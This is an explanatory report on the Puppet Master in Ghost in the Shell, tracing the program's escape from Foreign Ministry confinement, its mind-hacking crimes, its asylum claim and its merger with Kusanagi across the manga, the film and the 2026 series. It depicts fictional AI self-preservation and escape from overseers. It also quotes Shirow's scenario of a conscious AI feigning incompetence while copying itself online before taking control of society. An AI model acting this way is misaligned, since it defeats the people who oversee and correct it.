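# The Puppet Master in Ghost in the Shell: an artificial mind that asks for political asylum

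## The world of Ghost in the Shell and its main versions

The Puppet Master is a computer program in *Ghost in the Shell*, a Japanese science fiction story that Masamune Shirow began as a manga (a comic) in 1989 and Mamoru Oshii adapted into an animated film in 1995. In the film, a unit of Japan's Foreign Ministry builds the program for secret hacking work under the code name Project 2501. The program later speaks through a manufactured body in a police building, where it declares itself a living being and demands political asylum, the protection a state gives to someone fleeing persecution by another state. When officials demand proof that it is alive, it asks them to prove their own existence. Gunfire ends the argument before anyone reaches a decision.

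The story takes place in Japan in 2029, mostly in the fictional New Port City, whose streets Oshii modelled on Hong Kong. Computer networks cover the planet, but "countries and races are not yet obsolete", according to the film's opening caption as given in Scraps from the Loft's English transcript, *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*. The plot depends on this, because asylum makes sense only in a world that still has states, with borders, embassies and ministries that keep secrets from one another. Before the Puppet Master asks for asylum, a government programmer has tried to defect with a foreign diplomat's help, and the deposed leader of another country has asked Japan to take him in.

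### Ghosts, shells and cyberbrains

In Ghost in the Shell, a ghost is a mind or self. The official definition, on the franchise's site theghostintheshell.jp, is "something believed to be unique to humans and which separates them from machines". The word "believed" matters because people in the story assume that humans have ghosts and machines don't, and that assumption could be false. In everyday talk, the word also covers intuition. When a colleague points out that Major Motoko Kusanagi, the police officer at the centre of the story, has no evidence for a theory, she answers that she hears a whisper in her ghost.

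The film's technicians also treat a ghost as something instruments can detect. A doctor who examines the Puppet Master's body finds a pattern like the one that appears when somebody copies a real ghost, but without the damage that copying usually causes. The doctor does not take this as proof and says the rest is speculation until someone goes in and looks. So the laboratory can report a resemblance to a human ghost, but nobody explains what would count as more than that.

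A shell is the natural or manufactured body that holds a ghost, and people can change shells. After fighting late in the film destroys Kusanagi's adult body, her partner Batou finds her a replacement on the black market, and she wakes up with a child's body and voice.

A cyberbrain is a brain connected to computer networks by electronics. According to theghostintheshell.jp's *Cyberbrain*, tiny machines injected into the brain make the connection, which lets the owner search the net, exchange information with others and keep memories in external storage. In the most extreme cases, electronics replace almost the whole brain. Early in the film, Batou speaks to Kusanagi over a remote link and complains about all the noise in her brain, as if they were on a bad telephone line. A person with a cyberbrain can also use a deeper link to enter another's mind. The characters call this diving, and it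 is how Kusanagi eventually meets the Puppet Master.

Anything connected to a network can be attacked through it. Protective programs called barriers guard a cyberbrain, and a hacker who gets past them can reach the ghost. Ghost hacking means breaking into a person's cyberbrain to change memories or control actions. The clearest example in the film is a refuse collector who unknowingly helps attack the brain of a government interpreter. He thinks that his wife is divorcing him and keeping him from his daughter, and that he is breaking into his wife's mind. A friendly stranger in a bar showed him how to do it, and he uses telephones along his collection route. The police tell him that he has never had a wife or child and has lived alone for more than ten years. When he asks whether his old memory will come back, he is told that it will never fully return.

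The case is disturbing because the man acted for what felt like his own reasons. The hacker gave him a false past but did not control his limbs. The nickname "Puppet Master" comes from this kind of crime.

### Section 9 and Section 6

Kusanagi leads the assault team of Public Security Section 9, a small unit that handles terrorism, cybercrime and work the government wants kept secret. She is a full-body cyborg. Everything except her brain is manufactured, and her brain is augmented with electronics. Megatech, a company that makes classified bodies under government contract, built her body, or shell, and the state owns it. On a boat one evening, she and Batou discuss resigning. She is free to resign, but both of them would have to return their bodies and the augmented parts of their brains. As one of them remarks, "There wouldn't be much left after that."

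Her position is therefore closer to the Puppet Master's than her rank suggests, since both exist on hardware the government controls. She also doubts that she is human. She tells Batou that she may have died long ago, or that there may never have been a real "me". Batou answers that she has human brain cells in her titanium shell and that people treat her as human. Kusanagi replies that the way people treat her is the only thing that makes her feel human, and asks whether he has ever seen his own brain.

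Her colleagues have kept varying amounts of their original bodies. Batou, her second-in-command, is a former Ranger with prosthetic eyes, according to the character profiles in SciFi Japan's *THE GHOST IN THE SHELL (2026) Anime Series Official Press Notes*. Togusa, a former detective and the only married man on the team, has a cyberbrain in a mostly natural body. Kusanagi picked him for being different, because a team whose members all react alike is predictable. Daisuke Aramaki, the chief of Section 9, also has a natural body. He handles the group's politics and spends much of the film working out what the Foreign Ministry is hiding from him.

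Nakamura, who runs Section 6 in the Foreign Ministry's Treaties Bureau, is the one doing the hiding. His project team includes Dr. Willis, an American AI researcher. Its main programmer was Mizuho Daita, who tries to defect in the opening scene.

The two sections serve the same government but do not trust each other. When Nakamura comes to collect the Puppet Master's body, he brings the Foreign Minister's written approval, and Aramaki replies that the case falls within Section 9's jurisdiction. Nakamura has also smuggled in agents wearing thermoptic camouflage, which makes them nearly invisible and is illegal inside government buildings. Togusa works this out because the pressure sensors in the car park show too much weight for two men and the entrance doors took three seconds longer than usual to close behind them.

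Section 9 is still not a safe refuge for the Puppet Master. After the theft of the body, Aramaki says he would have handed it over and only wanted a deposition. He then orders Kusanagi to destroy the Puppet Master if she cannot recover it. The asylum request is also odd because the program is asking one arm of the Japanese state to protect it from another.

### The plot of the 1995 film

Section 6 wants to stop Daita from leaving the country, and Kusanagi kills the foreign diplomat who has offered him asylum. Soon afterwards, a hacker called the Puppet Master breaks into the brain of the Foreign Minister's interpreter. Section 9 traces the attack to a refuse collector and an armed thug, but both are victims with planted memories who know nothing about the hacker. Then a Megatech factory assembles a female body that nobody ordered. The body walks out, a truck hits it on the highway, and Section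 9 finds signs of a ghost in its head, which contains no human brain cells. Nakamura arrives to claim it and says that his team lured the Puppet Master into the body and killed the hacker's real one. The body interrupts to say that it never had another body, that it is a living being and that it wants asylum. Section 6's hidden agents open fire and carry it off. Ishikawa, Section 9's data investigator, discovers that Project 2501 began a year before the Puppet Master first appeared, which suggests that Section 6 is trying to recover a tool it lost control of. Kusanagi follows the stolen body to an abandoned building, attacks the tank guarding it and loses most of her own body before Batou arrives with a heavier gun. He connects her to the Puppet Master, which tells her that it became aware of itself while travelling through the networks. It lacks the reproduction and death of living organisms,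 and proposes that she merge with it so that it can have both. They merge as Section 6's snipers close in. The snipers destroy the Puppet Master's body, while Batou shields Kusanagi's head. Section 9 blames the affair on terrorists, the Foreign Minister resigns, and Kusanagi wakes in Batou's safe house in a child's body. She tells him that she is now neither the Major nor the Puppet Master, and leaves, wondering where to go in a net that is "vast and infinite".

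When asked in the film's English dialogue whether it is an artificial intelligence, the Puppet Master answers, "Incorrect. I am not an A.I." It calls itself a living, thinking entity, although it is plainly an AI by the ordinary meaning of the term, since programmers wrote it. The plot summary in SF Encyclopedia's *Ghost in the Shell* incorrectly says that the character claims to be an artificial intelligence.

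### From the manga to the 2026 series

Shirow's manga is a series of separate cases, and the Puppet Master takes up a small part of it. According to Anime News Network's *Who Is The Real Motoko Kusanagi?* (2017), most of the character's story fits into the first chapter in which it appears, and it then returns suddenly at the end to merge with Kusanagi. Oshii and his screenwriter, Kazunori Itō, made that story the main plot of the 1995 film and built other episodes around it. Many viewers think of this film first when they hear the title, according to Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* of the 2026 television episode with the asylum request.

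| Version | Date | Makers | Does the Puppet Master appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost in the Shell*, manga | Serialised 1989–90; book 1991 | Masamune Shirow; Kodansha (publisher) | Yes, in a few chapters |
| *Ghost in the Shell*, animated film | 1995 | Mamoru Oshii (director), Kazunori Itō (screenplay); Production I.G | Yes, throughout the plot |
| *Ghost in the Shell 2.0*, revised film | 2008 | Oshii; Production I.G | Yes, with a new Japanese voice actor |
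| *Ghost in the Shell*, live-action film | 2017 | Rupert Sanders (director); Paramount and DreamWorks | No; the hacker is a different character, Kuze |
| *The Ghost in the Shell*, television series | July–September 2026 | Mokochan (director), EnJoe Toh (scripts); Science Saru | Yes; it requests asylum in episode 7 and merges with Kusanagi in episode 10 |

The franchise includes other works not listed in the table. Oshii made a sequel, *Innocence*, in 2004. Kenji Kamiyama's television series *Stand Alone Complex*, which began in 2002, follows Section 9 in a separate history where Kusanagi never merges with Project 2501. A 2006 film from that series has a villain called the Puppeteer, who is easily confused with the Puppet Master. In October 2026 the makers of the new television series announced another animated project, again with Science Saru.

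### The English and Japanese dialogue

The character has two names in English. According to Anime News Network, the translated manga uses "Puppeteer", the film's subtitles usually use "Puppet Master", and both are correct. The film's characters mostly call the Puppet Master "he". When Aramaki asks about the pronoun, Nakamura explains that Dr. Willis is speaking generically and that nobody knows the hacker's sex.

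The larger difficulty is that the film's English dub translates the Japanese script loosely. In the dub, Kusanagi blames the noise in her brain on "a loose wire", while in the Japanese dialogue she blames it on menstruation. The dub therefore omits a pointed joke about her manufactured body that also bears on her later objection that she cannot have children.

There are also other English versions of the asylum scene. In the dub, the Puppet Master interrupts Nakamura with "You will not find a corpse. Because I have never possessed a body." The fan-written Ghost in the Shell Wiki has "There will be no corpse, because I never had a body." The difference is unimportant here. Quotations from the film in this report follow the dub, as transcribed by Scraps from the Loft, because many English-speaking viewers know the scene that way, but the dub is a poor guide to the subtleties of what Itō wrote.

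The Puppet Master describes its origin differently in the old dub and the 2026 series. In the dub it calls itself an entity "who was created in the sea of information", which leaves open who or what created it. In the 2026 series, as Bubbleblabber quotes the line, it is "a life form that arose spontaneously in the sea of information". This is a much stronger claim, because Section 6 could accept the dub's wording and still say that it built the Puppet Master and owns it. The series has a new script, so its wording cannot be used to correct the dub.

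## How Shirow's manga tells the story

Shirow's manga spreads the Puppet Master's story over almost fourteen months. Section 9 starts hunting the hacker on 27 July 2029, in the third chapter, "Junk Jungle". It then works on other cases for nearly a year before the runaway body turns up in "Bye Bye Clay", on 15 July 2030. The merger comes in "Ghost Coast", on 18 September. The film compresses these events and so omits what happens between the last two dates, when the authorities conclude that the Puppet Master is gone, and Kusanagi goes on trial and disappears.

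### The hunt in "Junk Jungle"

In "Junk Jungle", as in the film, the hacker works through people whose memories it has altered. Section 9 catches one of these accomplices but cannot remove his false memories. An essay on the manga from Fanbase Press, a comics website, quotes the explanation that the information in a dream or a simulated experience is "all real… and an illusion at the same time".

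In the same chapter, the team deports a colonel to the Gavel Republic, whose government he had been trying to overthrow. In the prologue, foreign diplomats offered asylum to a guilty Japanese man, and Kusanagi stopped them by opening fire. She and the team act for the Japanese state, so when a program later asks for asylum, its chances look poor.

The chapters in between introduce other machines with grievances. The Fuchikomas are Section 9's small walking tanks, each with its own artificial intelligence. In the fourth chapter, one of them proposes a revolt. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, another asks what they would do afterwards and realises that humans already do what it wants, such as changing its oil. Sutcliffe, in *The Real Ghost in the Shell* (2025), describes this as a labour dispute in the background of the book that never comes fully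 into focus.

"Robot Rondo", dated October 2029, is much darker. Robots turn violent, and Batou and Togusa discover that criminals have copied the minds of smuggled children into them. The copying process, called ghost dubbing, produces a defective copy, damages the child's brain and eventually kills the child. One officer suspects that the robots only want people to stop throwing them away. The chapter also explains why the film's technicians are puzzled to find no such damage in the Puppet Master's ghost.

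### The asylum request in "Bye Bye Clay"

When the program declares itself in "Bye Bye Clay", the government's side calls it "a program designed for self-preservation". It answers "I am not an AI" and describes itself as "a life-form spontaneously created from the sea of information" (English translation by Frederik L. Schodt and Toren Smith, quoted by Fanbase Press). The film has the same exchange. In its Japanese dialogue, the program asks for political asylum "as a life form" (*ichi seimeitai to shite*), according to the lecturer Kishida (岸田, 2014) in *『攻殻機動隊』のドラマツルギー* ("The Dramaturgy of Ghost in the Shell"). Kishida took the line from a Kodansha comic made from the film's images, so the line is good evidence for the film's wording but only indirect evidence for Shirow's.

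The film's English dub leaves out the word "spontaneously". The Japanese film uses the verb *hassei shita*, "arose" or "came into being", which does not imply a maker. The stronger claim in the 2026 series had therefore long been part of the story, but the dub weakened it. Because Section 6's programmers did write Project 2501, the claim makes sense only if it refers to the mind that later appeared in the program, not to the code.

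The captured body does not survive the episode. Kusanagi dives into its dying ghost, and TV Tropes describes what she witnesses as something close to an ascent to a higher plane of existence. She wonders whether the network she is in belongs to a vast electrical cloud "that creates life itself". Afterwards Section 9 assumes that the Puppet Master died with its body, but Kusanagi does not believe it.

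She turns out to be right. The officials have just heard the program deny being a mere machine, yet they still mistakenly assume that it exists in one place and stops working when somebody breaks it. Its request for asylum gets no answer, but the program no longer needs one, because the government thinks it is dead and will not look for it.

### Kusanagi's trial in "Brain Drain"

The next chapter, dated 9 September 2030, is about an Israeli plot to assassinate the Foreign Minister, and in it Kusanagi loses her place in the state. TV Tropes gives the fullest account of her case. During an operation, the man Section 9 is trying to capture comes up behind her, and she kills him by reflex. A camera records the killing, and prosecutors charge her with manslaughter in the line of duty. She walks out before the court reads its verdict to investigate the affair herself.

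She then fakes her death by letting somebody shoot a second body, which she operates by remote control, in the head. Shirow had prepared for this trick in an earlier chapter, where he remarks in a note on the death of an officer called Yano that the authorities sometimes send out death notices early for their own reasons.

Kusanagi has now done much the same as the Puppet Master did in July. Officials have watched a body fall and closed the case, while the mind they were after is somewhere else. Neither Kusanagi nor the Puppet Master can go back to the government that owns their hardware.

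Her comments on another killing suggest a further similarity between her and the Puppet Master. She says she did not know whether an enemy agent she shot was "himself" or even human. She thinks whoever programmed him was the real killer, and that she was "just an unwitting accomplice". The argument is self-serving, since she pulled the trigger. But if it excuses her, it should also excuse the Puppet Master for the crimes that Section 6 programmed it to commit, though not for anything it chose to do after it became self-aware.

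Shirow designed Section 9 to go beyond normal limits. In the manga, Aramaki says he created it to "identify and eliminate the sources of crime", and an essay on Kodansha's website for the franchise describes its members as law enforcers who end up outside the system they serve. Kusanagi does so within a single chapter, going from enforcing the law to hiding from it.

### The merger in "Ghost Coast" and the epilogue

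Nine days later, Kusanagi discovers that the Puppet Master is already in her cyberbrain, whereas in the film she dives into its mind. The Puppet Master, which is known for hacking into people's minds, proposes that the two of them merge permanently. It explains that copies of itself would be too alike to survive, so it needs to combine with someone different. According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, she is sceptical at first but eventually agrees.

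Kusanagi also gives up much less by agreeing to merge in the manga than she does in the film. In the film she is a serving officer who merges with the target of her own mission. In the manga she has no mission or job, and she may officially be dead. That makes her decision easier to understand, but it may also make it less free, because the Puppet Master approaches her when she has few other places to go.

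Kusanagi's old body is destroyed, and Batou puts her brain into a new one that he takes for a woman's. The merger has produced a new kind of being, but Shirow ends the story with a joke about anatomy. In the epilogue, Kusanagi tells Batou that the body is a man's and complains that learning to walk in it will take some time.

### Shirow's notes on machines, spirits and punishment

Shirow's notes and commentary fill more than thirty pages of the manga's complete English edition, according to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki. Many of the notes deal with engineering. He warns readers that cyberspace would not really look like anything, admits to drawing some vehicles out of scale, and explains that the Fuchikomas need fresh fluid for their neurochips every two months. Before the scene in which technicians build a cyborg, he tells readers to study a book on artificial organs by Yoshito Ikada.

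Shirow is vaguer about ghosts. The manga's gloss on the word, which Kishida quotes, is roughly "perhaps one should call it a soul". He goes further in his notes on channelling, which normally means receiving messages from spirits, and allows that cyborgs might do it too. He connects it with *kikō*, the Japanese name for the Chinese exercises that are supposed to direct the body's vital energy, and suggests that the voices some people with schizophrenia hear may be related. In his account, channellers tap into a phase of the universe that happens to be in step with their own workings, rather than reaching a humanlike god.

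Shirow's theory has no scientific support, but it fits what happens to Kusanagi. She hears whispers from her ghost and later a voice in her head that belongs to something in the network, and under the theory these might be the same sort of event. But when she sees the Puppet Master in the form of an angel, a note suggests that she may have imagined it, according to Nikkei Asia's *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator* (2025).

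In the notes, Shirow also gives his opinions on crime and punishment, including the death penalty. Courts in the manga can punish ghost dubbing with a mindwipe. One TV Tropes entry lists the alternative as death and another as life imprisonment, but both include wiping the brain. The state can therefore erase a human mind and keep the body, much as a programmer might delete faulty software, so human convicts already face the kind of erasure that threatens the Puppet Master.

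### Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine*

Shirow wanted to call the series "Ghost in the Shell", a title he took from Arthur Koestler's book *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967). His editor at *Young Magazine* asked for something flashier. Shirow came up with *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, roughly "mobile armoured riot police", and asked the magazine to print "Ghost in the Shell" somewhere too, even in small type.

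The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "the ghost in the machine" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to ridicule René Descartes's view that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing living inside a mechanical body. Koestler, who borrowed it, was mainly attacking behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain people through their responses to stimuli, which he thought left out most of what matters about a mind. He did not want to revive Descartes's view.

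Koestler proposed a hierarchy instead. He argued that a living thing consists of units that are both wholes and parts, which he called holons. A cell has its own internal order but is also part of an organ, which is part of a body. In this view, the difference between mind and mechanism is a matter of degree. A practised driver steers almost automatically, but if a child runs into the road, control of the steering passes to a higher, more conscious level. Koestler also believed that evolution had placed the newer, reasoning parts of the human brain on top of older, emotional ones without connecting them properly, and that this helped explain why people are so destructive.

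Shirow borrows loosely from this. His ghosts can be hacked and copied, and they move between bodies, so they are rather like the separate mind inside a machine that Ryle mocked. The merger is closer to Koestler's idea, because two complete minds become parts of a larger one. Kishida reproduces a definition of "ghost" from Japanese Wikipedia that is also closer to Koestler. It describes a hierarchy without top or bottom, in which higher levels loosely hold the lower ones together without fully controlling them. By that definition, almost everything has some kind of ghost, and the officials should ask what kind the Puppet Master has.

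### What Shirow has said about the Puppet Master and AI

Shirow rarely gives interviews, and in them he describes the merger less dramatically than his character does. In a three-part interview that begins with Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #01*, he says the manga was about people who gain new abilities from implants in their heads. He says the story led up to the first person to have a working AI as a companion, which runs on a network of tiny machines along the spinal nerves. He told Nikkei Asia that the merger was an "advanced functional enhancement" of humans and compared it to using a smartphone all the time. He said trains and telephones did not make anyone less human, and he counted AI among such technologies.

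In the manga, the Puppet Master denies being an AI and says it wants to join with Kusanagi as one living being with another. Shirow, in remarks made more than thirty years later, describes the result more modestly, as a person with an AI on board, and leaves out what the Puppet Master gets from the arrangement. His remarks do not settle how to read the manga, but they count against the idea that he wrote it mainly as a plea for the rights of machines.

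He seems more interested in how minds come about. He told Kodansha that the framework for all his stories grew out of the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway published in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Nobody makes any moves after the start, yet some patterns travel across the grid and others keep producing new ones, although neither behaviour is written into the rules. A "life-form spontaneously created from the sea of information" is a similar idea on a much larger scale. In the last part of the interview, *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #03* (2023), Shirow describes his theme as the Game of Life's answer to the question of what will become of humanity.

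He also says there that the Puppet Master has an earlier history. The first half, which ends when the Puppet Master begins to want the merger, belongs to *Pandora in the Crimson Shell: Ghost Urn*, a manga that began in 2012. He planned the second half as a separate work, *Glitch Witch*, which was on hold in 2023.

Shirow had discussed machines as people earlier, in an interview with one of the manga's translators (Schodt, 1998, *Masamune Shirow*). Asked whether robots would ever live in Japan as full members of society, he wondered whether a robot that could live with humans as an equal would still be a robot, or "just a human made of different materials". He did not expect to see it in his lifetime. He also described jumping spiders as life forms close to robots, with a goal programmed into them. The Puppet Master makes nearly the same argument when an official calls it a self-preserving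 program, replying that living things run on programs too. Shirow expected ordinary people to accept new technology quickly and the law to take a long time, and he joked about the lawsuits that would follow when a robot tripped and hurt a child.

In 2025 Shirow joked to Nikkei Asia that a conscious AI might "feign incompetence" while it copied itself across the internet and waited for humans to improve its power supply and automation. It would reveal itself only when it could reproduce without them, and might then take control of society. The Puppet Master, by contrast, announces itself in a police building when its body is broken and it has no way to reproduce. Shirow was cautious about AI that matches humans at most tasks, because AI still had trouble recognising its own mistakes. He expected its answers to moral questions to reflect the companies and countries that built it, and said that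 humans frightened him more.

### What Oshii and Itō kept, cut and moved

Shirow told Dark Horse Comics that anyone who animates a manga should at least rewrite the story (*Dark Horse Interview, 1995*). Shirow told Oshii to "do whatever you like", according to *Mamoru Oshii’s Drive to Increase Information and Immersion* (Asahara, 2024). Oshii told Asahara that he reread the manga about twenty times, worked out the basic plot in roughly a month and used every line of dialogue he could. Itō then wrote the screenplay.

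This explains why people disagree about how faithful the film is. The website Ganriki says the film reproduces the manga's prologue almost line for line, while Schodt calls the film "a completely different work" that lacks Shirow's playfulness. The film uses much of Shirow's dialogue in a mostly new plot. Scrmbl, which covers Japanese pop culture, says many of the manga's fans missed the Fuchikomas. The table lists the changes that affect the Puppet Master's story or its tone.

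| Oshii and Itō … | Element | In the manga | In the 1995 film |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | Kusanagi's attack on diplomats who offer asylum | Prologue | Opening scene |
| kept | The accomplice with false memories | "Junk Jungle", a year before the body appears | Shortly before the body appears |
| kept | The "self-preservation" exchange and "I am not an AI" | "Bye Bye Clay" | The asylum scene |
| kept | The joke that menstruation causes noise in Kusanagi's brain | Early pages | Opening scene, in Japanese only |
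| moved | Kusanagi's fear that she died long ago | "Megatech Machine 2", months before the body appears | After she sees the body |
| moved | The merger | Two months after the loss of the body | Moments before snipers destroy the body |
| combined | Kusanagi's contact with the program's mind | A dive in July and a meeting in September | One dive, which ends in the merger |
| cut | Kusanagi's manslaughter trial and faked death | "Brain Drain" | Absent |
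| cut | The Fuchikomas and their revolt | Several chapters | Absent |
| cut | The robots with children's minds | "Robot Rondo" | Absent |
| cut | Shirow's notes and most of his humour | Throughout | Absent |
| changed | Kusanagi's new body | A man's, which Batou mistakes for a woman's | A girl's |
| changed | Batou, as Kishida describes him | A muscular comic figure | A man secretly in love with Kusanagi |
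| added | A verse from 1 Corinthians about seeing dimly in a mirror | Absent | Kusanagi hears it on the boat |

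## What Project 2501 did for the Foreign Ministry and how it escaped

Oshii and Itō turned the Puppet Master's case into a mystery, so viewers of the film learn its history out of order. A programmer mentions Project 2501 in the first scene but never gets to say what it is. The program explains itself to Kusanagi more than an hour later, after Nakamura has lied about it at length.

### The project and the "bug"

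Nakamura tells Aramaki that he put together Dr. Willis's team to catch the Puppet Master, but Ishikawa discovers that the team started work on Project 2501 a year before the hacker appeared. He also learns that Willis is head of strategic research at a company called Neutron. The ministry has blocked access to everything else, so Ishikawa has to guess the rest.

The program seems to have worked unnoticed for part of that year. It tells Kusanagi that it knew of her "long before my notoriety" through the networks she used. By the time Section 9 takes up the case, the Puppet Master is wanted internationally for stock manipulation, illegal information gathering, political engineering and several acts of terrorism. The police think the hacker is an American who is new to Japan.

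In its own, shorter confession, the program admits to industrial espionage, manipulating intelligence and installing programs in people's ghosts for the benefit of organisations and individuals it does not name. Nobody in the film says who wanted the stock manipulation or what the terrorist acts were.

At some point while travelling through the networks, the program became self-aware. It tells Kusanagi this in one sentence, without explaining the cause or describing the moment it happened. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki attributes the change to the large amount of information the program had gathered and the unusual way it had processed it, but this is a fan's explanation that no character offers. The programmers had not set out to build a mind. They regarded the program as a bug and planned to isolate it in a physical body.

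In the first scene, the foreign diplomat assures Daita, the main programmer, that any program has bugs and that a man of his ability could fix this one. Daita answers that the team isn't certain Project 2501 is a bug. He starts to explain the project's original purpose, but the film cuts away to Kusanagi. Daita knew how the program worked and doubted the official view of it, so Section 6 had good reason to stop him from leaving. The film does not reveal what happens to him.

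This conversation takes place before the attack on the interpreter, since a ministry official thanks Aramaki for his help with the defection shortly before the film turns to that attack. If Daita's "bug" is the awareness that the program later describes, Project 2501 was probably already aware of itself when it attacked the interpreter. Daita never says what the bug does, so this is an inference, but it affects how much blame the program deserves.

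### The attack on the Foreign Minister's interpreter

A revolution has overthrown the junta that ruled the Gavel Republic, a fictional developing country. The new government wants financial aid from Japan, and the two sides will hold secret talks the next day. Colonel Maless, who led the junta, is in Japan seeking asylum. The ministry official tells Aramaki that Japan can refuse the aid and treat Maless as a refugee, or give the aid and deport him. The official would rather deport him, by force if necessary, but needs "a politically acceptable reason".

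Then somebody breaks into the interpreter's brain through a data line. Aramaki suspects the Puppet Master means to use her to assassinate the delegates. The technicians estimate the intruder needs about two hours to get past her barrier and reach her ghost. They plan to leave the connection open until then, so she stays under attack while Batou and Ishikawa trace the signal by car.

Batou and Ishikawa keep arriving at telephones that the caller has just left. A man who missed the rubbish collection tells them that he saw the refuse collector making a call. Kusanagi works out that the source moves every seven minutes because it is on a truck, and she looks up the route in the Sanitation Department's network. Somebody apparently notices, because the truck gets a phone call asking why the police want to know about its rounds. The refuse collector panics and drives off to warn the friendly stranger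 who gave him the hacking software, leading the police to the gunman.

The gunman fires high-velocity bullets that pierce Kusanagi and Togusa's armoured van and wreck his own weapon. He escapes under thermoptic camouflage, but Kusanagi catches him. He says he won't talk, but what he believes about himself and the job is false. He thinks he is Tsuan Gen Fang, 28, a member of a militant immigrant organisation, and that Gavel's embassy and its military attaché hired him a week earlier, for $100,000, to attack the secret talks. Batou checks the police records and identifies him as a violent dealer in dubious goods, nicknamed Corgi, who has no connection with Gavel.

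Like the refuse collector, the gunman acted for a reason the hacker had invented. A program without a body could not have handed the gunman his armour-piercing ammunition or camouflage suit, so it must have had suppliers or human help, but nobody in Section 9 asks about this.

The gunman loses nearly all memory of who he is. When Kusanagi asks whether he remembers his mother's name or face, where he was born, or anything happy from his childhood, he does not answer. The refuse collector loses his past twice, first when the hacker overwrites his memories and again when the police tell him that the new ones are false. He had shown his workmate a photograph that he believed showed his little girl, but Tsukamoto points out in *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime* that it shows him with a dog.

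Nobody can fully restore the refuse collector's real memories. Ishikawa warns him that traces of the false ones may remain, so he may go on missing a daughter he knows he never had.

Tsukamoto concludes that people need their memories to be who they are. This fits the gunman well, but the refuse collector is a harder case, because someone is plainly still there to be upset by the news. He has feelings of his own but can no longer tell which of them come from his life.

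The interpreter simply disappears from the story. Nobody says whether the intruder reached her ghost.

### Why the ministry might attack its own interpreter

Much later, Ishikawa reminds Aramaki that the attack took place just when the ministry wanted an excuse to deport Maless, and suggests that the ministry was using the Puppet Master to get its way.

The attacker's choice of virus supports him. HA3 is so outdated that Togusa wonders why a brilliant hacker would bother with it. Using an old virus makes sense if the attacker wanted the police to follow the trail. Even before the arrests, Kusanagi suspected that somebody might be using Maless as a pawn, though she admitted she had no evidence.

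But the false trail does not clearly point to Maless. The gunman's planted memories implicate Gavel's embassy, which ought to represent the new government. The embassy would have little reason to sabotage its own government's request for money unless the attaché was still loyal to the colonel, and the film does not say so. *Mensch und Gesellschaft in Oshii Mamorus Ghost in the Shell* ("People and Society in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell"; Schnellbächer, 2007) treats Maless as the intended victim. In either case, the ministry could argue that Maless's presence was dangerous. Ishikawa's theory is the best explanation available, but it rests on motive and timing.

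The plan may also have worked. While Batou reports that the gunman is a puppet, Aramaki has three squads waiting to enter a house, but nobody names the people inside. If the squads have come for Maless, whom the team deports in the manga, the ministry got what it wanted even though Section 9 had already seen through the gunman's story.

Schnellbächer argues that the ministry used Section 9 as a tool twice, in the opening killing and in the hunt for the interpreter's attacker. The hunt is a convincing example if Ishikawa is right that the police followed a trail the ministry had laid. The killing is a less clear example, because it protected the ministry's secret but Nakamura may not have requested it. According to the plot summary at Scraps from the Loft, he did, but in the dialogue Togusa worries about interfering with Section 6, and the official remarks that Nakamura wasn't grateful.

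Corrupt politicians, development aid and political asylum all feature in this part of the plot, and Schnellbächer notes that they were current issues in Japan in the 1990s.

### Three accounts of how the program entered the body

The film contains three accounts of how the Puppet Master ended up in the body from the Megatech factory. Nakamura gives the first, and the Puppet Master gives the other two.

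| | Nakamura, to Aramaki | The Puppet Master, at Section 9 | The Puppet Master, to Kusanagi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it was before | An American hacker with a human body | Something that had never had a body | A program that became aware of itself |
| Why it entered the body | Willis's team studied its habits and lured it in | It could not overcome Section 6's "reactive barriers" | Its programmers meant to confine it in a body, and it could not overcome the barriers |
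| What it did freely | Nothing | Its demand for asylum | Its attempt to stay at Section 9 |
| What the speaker wants | To take the body away | Asylum | A merger |

Nakamura's account is false on the main point. He agrees with Aramaki that Section 6 killed the hacker's real body. Minutes later, he has forgotten this lie, as the Ghost in the Shell Wiki observes, and dismisses the request for asylum on the grounds that the speaker is programmed for self-preservation.

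Better evidence that Project 2501 had escaped comes after the theft of the body, when Nakamura wonders why it would "run to Section 9". Willis jokes that it might have a girlfriend there. The two men have no reason to deceive each other, and Nakamura would hardly ask this if the program had fallen into his trap.

He was probably telling the truth about wanting the program in a body, since the program tells Kusanagi the same thing. The trap he describes and the barriers the program describes may well be the same operation. Section 6 closed off the networks to force the program into a body where it could be confined, but the program escaped in a body that nobody had secured.

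This also explains how the program can say both that it had no way out and that it acted freely. In Schnellbächer's summary of the asylum scene, which draws on the Japanese book of the film, the program says that Section 6 drove it into the body but that it wanted to reach Section 9. Although it was forced to flee, it could still decide where to seek help.

It is less certain who operated the factory. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki credits the program, and Kusanagi reasons that somebody had to break through high-level barriers to get the body built. But after the theft, Aramaki concludes that Section 6 forced the Puppet Master into a body through Megatech. The program never says it ordered the body.

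The program is still the likelier culprit. Section 6 would have been foolish to choose a factory that supplies Section 9, and even more foolish to let the body walk out. According to the wiki, the body stepped in front of the truck on purpose so that Section 9 would collect it. Nobody in the film suggests this, although the program could have guessed that a runaway Megatech body would end up with Section 9.

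Lozano-Méndez (2015), in *Mamoru Oshii's Exploration of the Potentialities of Consciousness*, asks how a mind with such expanded capabilities could fit entirely inside one electronic brain. A later scene strengthens his doubt. When Section 6's snipers take aim at the stolen body, somebody breaks through their frequency code and stops them from firing, and the Ghost in the Shell Wiki attributes this to the Puppet Master. Perhaps its link to Kusanagi gave it a way out, or perhaps the body never held all of it. If part of it remained on the networks, shooting the body could not have destroyed it, and its claim that it can now die would be doubtful.

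### Responsibility for the crimes

Nakamura objects that Japan does not offer freedom to criminals. Refugee law determines whether crimes like these would exclude an applicant from refugee status, but whether the program deserves blame for them depends on what it understood and whether it could have refused.

The case for blaming Project 2501 for anything it did before it became aware of itself is weak, because there was no one in the program to make a decision. Responsibility falls on the people who built it and chose its targets. Its use of "I" when it lists its past activities to Kusanagi proves little, since an adult can say "I broke that window when I was two" without accepting guilt.

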